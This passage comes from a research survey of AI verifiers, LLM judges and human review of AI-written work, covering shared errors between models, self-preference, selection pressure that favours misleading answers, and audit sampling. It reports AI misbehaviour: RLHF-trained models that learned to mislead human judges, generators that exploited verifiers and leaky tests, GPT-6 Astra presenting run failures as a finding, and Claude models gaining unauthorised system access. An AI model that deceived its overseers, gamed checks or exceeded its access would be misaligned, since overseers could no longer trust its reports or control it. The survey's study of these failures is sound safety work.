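GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms would have been useful to the authors. The other two models' leads over the best reviewer could be due to chance. Choosing the best reviewer with hindsight sets a demanding standard for AI. But the researchers told the models to give at most five criticisms and to quote evidence for each. The human reviewers made about nine on average and did not know they would be scored this way. Reviewers who mention typos as well as serious flaws lower their percentage of useful criticisms without harming the authors.

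The percentages also don't measure what each reviewer missed. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 59% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms. The scientists' ratings were also a matter of opinion, and two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

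Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers without relying on opinion. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. For all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This fits Wentworth's concern that an AI may fail to mention what a paper leaves out. Litvak did not count false alarms or ask human reviewers to look for the errors.

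### Whether more computation buys better judgement

People get tired of rereading the same work, but an AI can judge it as many times as the user will pay for. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to use that extra computation. Their method, which needs no training, first gets more information from each judgement. A model that gives a piece of work 4 out of 5 may have been almost as likely to give it 5, so the method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the most likely one. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the work gets 4.4.

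Weighted scoring helps when two attempts look similar. On one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query. In 100 trials, an ordinary AI judge preferred the correct attempt to a failed one 12 times and gave them the same score 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would have made it right about 56 times. With weighted scores on a 20-point scale, the judge preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the failed one 23 times.

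Kwok and colleagues measured how often the verifier ranked a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Change to the verifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A finer scale, from 1 level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| More passes, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three separate criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

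Sixteen times as many passes improved accuracy by less than three points. The expected squared error of an averaged score is

bias² + variance/K,

where K is the number of independent passes. More passes shrink the variance, the part of the error that changes from one pass to the next. They leave the bias, the error that every pass repeats, exactly as it was. A model that consistently misreads a difficult case will misread it on the hundredth pass too, just as a thousand judges with the same blind spot are no better than five.

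The verifier could still improve the work of a stronger model. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, and 83.1% of attempts succeeded. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, chose among the five, the success rate rose to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, it achieved about a quarter.

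Extra effort also helps AI code reviewers. Shen and colleagues found that moving Claude Opus 5.5 from its low to its high effort setting cut the share of faulty changes it accepted from 67% to 45%. For one small OpenAI model, Yang and colleagues found that more reasoning raised the share of bugs caught from 36% to 57%, but at 23 times the cost. A prompt that encouraged wider exploration was much better value, raising the share of bugs caught by up to 5.8 percentage points for 10% more money. None of these experiments tested how much people would improve with extra time.

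### Where AI has passed human reviewers

These comparisons support different conclusions for different tasks:

| Task | Against typical reviewers | Against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in short programs | AI was ahead by 2024, with more false alarms | No fair test |
| Finding bugs in pull requests | AI finds many bugs that reviewers miss, but nobody has compared false alarms | No fair test |
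| Deciding whether a contest proof is correct | Not tested separately | About level with experts working quickly |
| Giving partial credit for a proof | Results are mixed | Experts are ahead |
| Criticising scientific papers | AI beats the weakest reviewer of each paper | GPT-5.2 makes a larger share of useful criticisms than the best reviewer, but is less often correct |

Newer models now outperform most of those tested, so AI may do better than the table shows. For pull requests, a fairer test would give an AI and a project's own senior engineers the same unreleased changes, some of them faulty, and compare their false alarms and hours spent. None of these studies compares AI with experts on new research proofs, legal contracts or business reports, where a wrong verdict may take months or years to discover.

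## Errors that verifiers share with generators, and answers shaped to pass

A verifier can compare well with human reviewers in a test and still let faulty work through once people rely on it. It may misunderstand the same things as the model that did the work, in which case its approval adds little evidence that the work is correct. If developers train a generator to pass the verifier's checks, the generator can learn to produce the kinds of faulty work the verifier accepts. A catch rate measured on a fixed collection of other models' work may not reveal either problem.

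### When several checks miss the same fault

Monperrus's proposal to have several models approve each change works only if the models make different mistakes. Three checks that each catch 80% of faults will together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, if their misses are independent. Now suppose that one fault in ten is invisible to all of them, perhaps because a software library changed after the developers had trained every model. If each check still catches 80% of faults overall, it must catch eight-ninths of the visible ones. The share of faults that n checks all miss is then

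0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Missed, if independent | Missed, if one fault in ten is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A second check is worth having in both cases. With a shared blind spot, the third and later checks add almost nothing, and measuring the catch rate of a single check does not reveal this.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

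p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, will both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that accepts 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate second checker can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first checker's.

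### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random from three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Accurate models had more errors in common than inaccurate ones. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

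Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

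where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

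These figures probably overstate how often judges would share errors on a proof or a program. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may be different readings of an ambiguous sentence. Still, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two responses.

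Multiple-choice tests can also understate how often models share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all 67 models in a group get the same question wrong, because no method of choosing among their answers can help with those questions. This almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, where there are only a few options and at least one of the 67 models is likely to guess correctly. It did happen in open-ended mathematics and programming, and on some of the same science questions once models had to write their own answers. On the open-ended questions, correlations between pairs of models also understated how often all of them failed, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

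When models agree on an answer marked wrong, they may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong. In a small comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer to a difficult science question with high confidence. On one question, all four models tested chose D, while the key gave B.

### What a second model adds

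One way to reduce shared errors is to use a verifier from a different model family. Lu and colleagues found that this improved accuracy more than having a model check its own work or that of a closely related model. The benefit shrank as the generator's and verifier's own answers to the problems became more similar.

Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from pairing models of different families. They had 15 openly available models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity using a simple classifier called a probe. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to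 29%, so choosing a checker only because it comes from another company could easily result in a pair that accepts many of the same false claims.

Both results could be right, because the studies tested different things. Lu and colleagues had verifiers judge answers that another model had worked out, and a verifier from the same family might repeat the reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In the other study, two models judged claims that neither had written. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. If so, using a verifier from a different family could help more in that case.

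Another possible remedy is to have the model review the finished work in a fresh session, without seeing the conversation that produced it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared this with using a different model. The test used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, containing 150 planted errors. Claude's score rose from 27.1% to 28.6% when it reviewed them in a fresh session, a difference that could be due to chance. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of error reports that were correct.

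Combining reviews from different models helped more. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better at reviewing Claude's work than Claude itself. This evidence is fairly weak because Song could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews, but it is consistent with the formula, in which the second checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence.

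People can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each checker a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two checkers both do this, they share an error. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, the researchers detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written verdicts, depending on the test. In the rest, both checkers accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth. A checker trained to be consistent will make more of its errors this way, so the method may be least effective on the best-trained checkers.

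### Self-preference

A model that checks its own work may also favour it, a bias called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), three models judged summaries of articles and favoured their own, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and found large differences between models. On one set of questions, the results ranged from one model underrating itself by 38% to another overrating itself by 90%.

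A model's high rating of its own work is not always bias, because a model that writes better answers should rate them higher. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's ratings of its own answers with separate judgements of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that cannot answer a question may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and if that answer happens to be its own, the vote looks like self-preference. When the paper subtracted a baseline measured in cases where the judge could not favour itself, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. However, these accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the earlier work had measured, so much of the effect seems to be real.

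Knowing who wrote something can by itself bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements selected from a common list, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. When the researchers added labels, the judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another model's, even if the labels were false. Removing the author's name is therefore a simple precaution.

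It will not remove errors of understanding, though. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and hid which model had given each answer. Even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had given itself. A model that misreads a shadow on a scan when answering may well misread it again when checking. Matters of taste, such as the choice of story requirements, involve no comparable mistake to repeat.

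Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found that models doing research tasks preferred their own output to better work by people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how the group gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard expected of employees on any task, and on research tasks the models also struggled to pick out the key findings. The results don't show whether the models would also have preferred another model's output to the human work. Either way, a manager could not rely on these models to identify when a person's draft was better.

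An earlier round of the project shows why the choice of key findings matters for checking. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models being tested too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the finished report might find that conclusion reasonable, because the evidence against it was in the experiment's settings. Models can recognize some of their own faults, though, as the agents' reviews of their own papers in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* showed.

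### How selection favours a verifier's mistakes

The generator and verifier would share errors even if the generator had never been trained against the verifier. Such training adds a different problem, because the generator then produces more of whatever answers the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

Suppose 50% of a generator's answers are sound, 49% have ordinary faults, and 1% have a misleading fault that looks like good work to the verifier. The verifier accepts 90% of the sound answers, 10% of those with ordinary faults, and 95% of the misleading ones. Overall, it rejects 88% of the faulty answers, which would look respectable in a test. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by the share that the verifier accepts, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%.

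| Rounds of training | Sound | Ordinary faults | Misleading faults | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 90.2% |
| 50 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 18.3% | 0.0% | 81.7% | 94.1% |

By the tenth round of training, the ordinary faults have gone and nearly all the answers are sound. But misleading answers pass slightly more often than sound ones, so they gradually displace them. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. Misleading answers can spread this way even if the generator has no intention to deceive.

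If the verifier had accepted 85% of the misleading answers instead of 95%, sound answers would have kept their advantage and the misleading ones would have disappeared. The danger depends on whether the generator can produce any kind of faulty answer that the verifier accepts more often than sound work, and we can't tell much about that from an average error rate. Random errors are much less harmful because they don't consistently favour one kind of faulty answer over sound ones, which is why Gupta and Joshi's result covers only random errors.

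Filtering has a similar effect without any training. If 1% of attempts contain a fault that earns the highest possible score, a group of five attempts has a 5% chance of including one, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Generating more attempts therefore gives the verifier more good work to choose from, but also more chances to choose a faulty attempt.

### Judges that models learned to satisfy

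Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards based on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made people more likely to approve the models' answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

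Leo Gao and two colleagues found a similar problem in 2023 when they optimised a model's answers against a learned judge. The judge's scores could keep improving after those from a more reliable reference judge had begun to fall. The *ScalePRM* generators that earned perfect scores by answering a different problem are a more recent example.

In most cases the cause is less clear. The fixed verifier in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* may have made more errors because the generator learned to exploit it, or because the generator's remaining errors were subtler. Score inflation in refinement loops is ambiguous in the same way.

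Some generators don't learn to exploit their verifiers' errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models from three families trained on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. In one family, the measure of false acceptances fell slightly during training, whereas exploitation would have raised it. On tasks not used in training, the effects varied in direction between families, and the evidence was inconclusive in two of the three.

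### Why training can tolerate a poor verifier

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) present stronger counter-evidence in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small Qwen3 models on questions in medicine, law and finance, using 12 different AI graders. The graders checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it tells the patient to see a doctor. Three leading models then scored the trained models on new questions and provided the reference verdicts used to measure each grader's accuracy.

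The table gives results for some of the graders on difficult medical questions. The last two columns show the final scores, out of a maximum of 1, for trained models with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with reference verdicts | 8B model's score | 1.7B model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
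| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A grader that disagreed with the reference on about a third of criteria still nearly doubled the larger model's score. Gemma 4 26B did as well as any grader in the table, and grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference graders. Across all three fields, it achieved on average about 95% of the best grader's improvement.

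Part of the explanation is that this kind of training compares different answers to the same question. If a grader wrongly gives every answer credit for the same criterion, the differences between their scores don't change, so the model learns the same thing. Each answer is also graded on many criteria, so a single mistaken verdict has little effect on its score. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers randomly reversed test results in programming tasks. With up to 20% reversed, models performed within about one point of those trained on correct results.

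The two studies therefore covered random errors and the errors that ready-made graders make. They did not test errors that a generator learns to exploit, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the medical training lasted about 100 rounds. A more capable generator, or one trained for longer, might find weaknesses that these models did not. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yixin Liu and colleagues in which trained models did exploit AI judges' biases.

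All the final scores also came from AI models. If the grader used in training and the three reference models share a blind spot, answers that exploit it would count as improvements. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's reference verdicts and found no errors. That is reassuring, but if one verdict in 20 were wrong, they would still have had about an 8% chance of finding no errors.

Some results suggest that poor graders can still do damage. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference almost as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every model trained with it got worse, and the researchers could not establish why. With LFM2 24B as the grader, the smallest model's medical answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one. With every grader, answers in law and finance grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum allowed. The researchers could not tell how much of the extra length was useful detail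 and how much was padding that the graders rewarded.

Cheap graders are sensible for training small models on work like this, provided developers check the results separately. The findings don't support relying on one to decide whether finished work is good enough to use. A grading error that has little effect on training when averaged over thousands of answers can still mislead the person who receives the misgraded answer.

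### Checks that are harder to exploit

Developers can replace or retrain the verifier as the generator changes, which kept its error rate falling in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. But retraining needs new information about which verdicts were wrong, because a verifier trained on its predecessor's labels may repeat the same mistakes.

Running the work provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Tests and AI reviewers tend to miss different faults. Hu and Chong's trained verifier accepted more than a third of the coding attempts that had failed tests, while the AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues studied rejected up to 55% of the faulty changes that had passed tests. Using both kinds of check should therefore catch considerably more faults than using either alone. Models can exploit tests that developers use as rewards, so developers should keep at least some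 tests out of training.

Human grades kept out of training can reveal errors that a system's own verifiers miss. At the 2026 mathematical olympiad, Nvidia's own verifiers and a jury of other companies' models each gave its system about two points more than the official graders did. In this small case, the other companies' models made much the same mistake as Nvidia's verifiers, and only the human grades revealed it.

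Carefully grading a modest number of answers can reveal a serious problem. After 50 rounds in the example above, 23% of answers have misleading faults, so a person who grades ten answers has a 93% chance of seeing at least one. After ten rounds, only 3.3% of answers have such faults, so the chance is 29%, and the person would have to grade about 100 answers to raise it to 97%.

AI judges can reduce the number of human grades needed to measure a system's quality. But a judge no stronger than the system it grades cannot cut that number by more than half, according to a proof by Florian Dorner and two colleagues, which Plesner and colleagues cite. Human graders must also be able to recognise the errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training had made wrong answers harder for people to spot in the few minutes they had, so a quick look at a sample could miss the answers that the verifier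 had wrongly accepted.

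## What people still have to check when AI does the checking

Software teams have begun to use AI for code review, but people still review the code too. In 2026 LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations often rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Yet 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

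Manual review can involve much less than reading every line. In the same survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people see review as the bottleneck. The answers about what causes delays are also opinions, and Chen and Stratton's company records fit other causes equally well.

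### How much agent-written code people review

Public records show fewer signs of human review than the survey does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had only AI review, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

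The low figure reflects the projects more than how people treat agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's. These figures don't include people who read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

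Other researchers found a very different rate in similar data. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) drew on the same collection but kept only closed pull requests in more popular projects, and found a human comment on 9,799 of 11,048, or 89%. The choice of projects probably explains part of the difference, and how each study defined a human comment may explain the rest.

It is also unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involve anyone besides the author. Independent review has become more common if the agent counts as the author and the person who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, but it has declined sharply if the agent is a tool, because that person is then checking their own work.

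Very fast merges are stronger evidence that some code goes unchecked. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Some of these changes may have been trivial, or somebody may have read them before submission. When people do review agents' code, they seem to work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that agents' code goes through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

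Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how much people comment on code in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. If code rose by 183% and the number of comments stayed the same, the rate would fall to 35%. The decline is therefore roughly what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. Wordier code would also lower the rate, even if reviewers were just as careful.

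### Reading what the verifier flags

If people cannot read everything closely, a verifier can select what they read. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. The verifier flags 80 of the faulty changes and 45 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Accepted | 20 | 855 | 875 |

People now read 125 changes instead of 1,000, and 64% of the changes they read are faulty, up from 10%. But 20 of the 875 changes accepted without human review are also faulty, or about one in 44.

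Reviewers who read only the flagged changes learn nothing about those 20, and they may not notice if the verifier gets worse. If it started catching 40 faults instead of 80, they would have 85 changes to read instead of 125, and fewer of those would be faulty. They might easily conclude that the agents had improved.

### Sampling what the verifier passes

To learn about the accepted changes, somebody has to read some of them. If a person reads a random 100 of the 875, the chance that the sample contains none of the 20 faults is

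(775/875) × (774/874) × … × (756/856) ≈ 0.09.

The first fraction is the chance that one particular fault is among the 775 changes outside the sample, and the other 19 are the corresponding chances for the remaining faults. A clean sample is therefore reassuring but far from conclusive. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. An auditor who notices only 60% of them has about a 24% chance of finding none.

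The number of audits needed depends mainly on how common faults are. To have a chance d of finding at least one when a share f of the items is faulty, an auditor needs to check

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

items, rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues give the figures for the last three rows below, and the first row applies the formula to the example. It treats the supply of changes as unlimited, so it slightly overstates the number needed for a batch of 875.

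| Share faulty | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Auditing on this scale measures how reliable the verifier is but catches few of the faults it misses. A sample of 100 contains about two of the 20 faults on average, so about 18 still reach users. But the audits can warn the team if the verifier gets much worse. If a tenth of accepted changes were faulty, 22 audits would probably find at least one of them.

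Auditors will also want to check changes that seem risky, because checking these finds more faults per hour. They need to record those results separately, because a sample chosen for risk cannot show how common faults are overall. Bodkin and colleagues recommend keeping a random portion for this reason. Few companies seem to have figures to compare with their audits, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

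### Judging criticisms instead of whole works

A person can save more time by reading the verifier's report instead of the whole change. If reading a change takes 30 minutes and confirming a reported fault takes five, checking the 125 flagged changes takes a person about 10 hours instead of 63. In LeadDev's survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

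*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology start-up who had an agent review other agents' work and then checked its findings. On one pull request, a test that had passed in the automatic run failed three times out of five when the engineer ran it on a local machine. The engineer could not have got this evidence by reading the agent's report. But according to the study, a person who validates an agent's findings may also miss whatever the agent missed. The start-up's records also show only that somebody approved the change, not whether that person read all of it or just the agent's comments.

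Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of an AI search that missed relevant records. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. To find out how often this had happened, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for test records in which Claude might have had internet access, and identified three incidents among roughly 141,000 records. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Checking the three reported incidents more carefully would not have revealed it.

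Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again was a useful test, but because the four were similar, it is weak evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident.

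### Writing the specification

A verifier also needs to know what the work is supposed to do. Suppose a function removes duplicate entries from a customer list. A specification might require that no entry appear twice in the result, but an empty list meets that requirement. Requiring that every original customer still appear rules out the empty list, but it leaves open whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at the same address are one customer, and which of two phone numbers to keep. Somebody who knows the business has to decide. If the generator guesses wrong and the verifier makes the same guess, the verifier will approve the mistake.

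Formal proofs reduce what people have to check but don't eliminate it. Mathematicians who want to rely on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis can concentrate on its final statement once they know that nobody has bypassed the kernel. The statement should say that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, and its terms should have their usual definitions. Checking this is far less work than following a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

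A small mistake in stating a famous problem can make it trivial. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes instead that every such number is the sum of two numbers p and q, where q is prime if p is prime. Choosing p = 1 satisfies this, because 1 is not prime and so q doesn't have to be prime either. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

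People can catch some of these slips by trying cases with known answers. For example, 11 is not the sum of two primes, but the faulty condition accepts it as 1 + 10. Lean's conventions can cause subtler problems. Lean defines division by zero as zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers also gives zero. A statement that looks right to someone used to ordinary notation may therefore mean something else in Lean.

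The four kinds of human work grow at different rates as AI produces more. The table compares the original example with one in which agents submit ten times as many changes of the same quality.

| Human work | With 1,000 changes | With 10,000 changes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged changes | 125 changes | 1,250 changes | Everything the verifier accepts |
| Sampling accepted changes | 100 changes | 100 changes | Most accepted changes |
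| Judging criticisms | 125 reports | 1,250 reports | Faults the verifier does not report |
| Writing specifications | One per task | One per task | Whether the work meets them |

As the volume of changes grows, only the sample stays the same size, because the number of audits depends on the fault rate and hardly at all on the volume. A team that reads every flagged change will eventually run short of reviewers again, unless the verifier raises fewer false alarms or the agents make fewer mistakes.

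### Whether people should keep reading everything

In the example, if reviewers read all 875 accepted changes and caught 60% of the remaining faults, they would find 12 more. That is about 73 readings per fault, or about $3,650 at $50 a reading, which is cheap for finding an error in a payment system but expensive for finding a misplaced button. If reviewers tend to miss the same faults as the verifier and catch only 20% of those that remain, the cost rises to about $10,900 per fault.

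Monperrus would stop requiring human review of routine changes. One objection is that reviewers are also supposed to notice when a change doesn't fit the design of the whole system, but he argues that design documents and dedicated design reviews do this better. Another objection concerns privacy and fairness, and he would examine effects on both when a team sets its requirements and again after release. People would still make these judgements, but at other stages, so his proposal saves less human time than simply removing review would.

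Few people want to abolish human review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests, and only one would do away with both pull requests and human review. Fourteen documents described reviewing riskier changes more closely. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. For changes to payments, access rules or database structure, he would bring in an engineer who owns that part of the system.

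That approach depends on recognising a risky change before anyone has read it closely. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system. Rules based on which files a change touches would help flag changes to payment and access code, but would miss a harmless-looking change elsewhere that breaks payments or access.

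Bodkin and colleagues think people need to understand AI-written work even when AI has checked it, at least in advanced AI development. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In their view, approval without understanding is meaningless, and nobody has yet shown that AI review is an adequate substitute.

In the comprehension audits they propose, independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral examination. The contributors get short notice and may not use AI to produce their answers. They don't have to read every line, but between them they must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. If they can't, the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until they can.

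Monperrus expects agents to keep people informed by explaining changes on request. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, such explanations would be enough only if someone could then explain the work without the agent's help. No leading AI company has tried the proposed audits, and the grading rules are untested. People might cram for an audit, and auditors who depend on a company for access or income might be reluctant to fail it. Contributors who understand their work well enough to pass could also have missed the same fault as the verifier.

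### Evidence of over-reliance

These audits respond to a concern that people who rely on AI stop checking it properly. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI weakened the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without saving significant time on average. In a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who used language models to write essays remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

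These experiments are about learning and writing, so they are more direct evidence about the erosion of expertise than about whether reviewers approve faulty work because an AI has passed it. Researchers could test the second question by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty changes and telling only one group that an AI had approved them. If that group caught fewer faults, the AI's approval would have made the human check less useful.

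Over-reliance also depends on what people feel accountable for. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Responsibility for AI-reviewed code is often unclear. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent of respondents chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it. Naming someone may encourage more careful checking, but a person without the time and knowledge to check would only take the blame.

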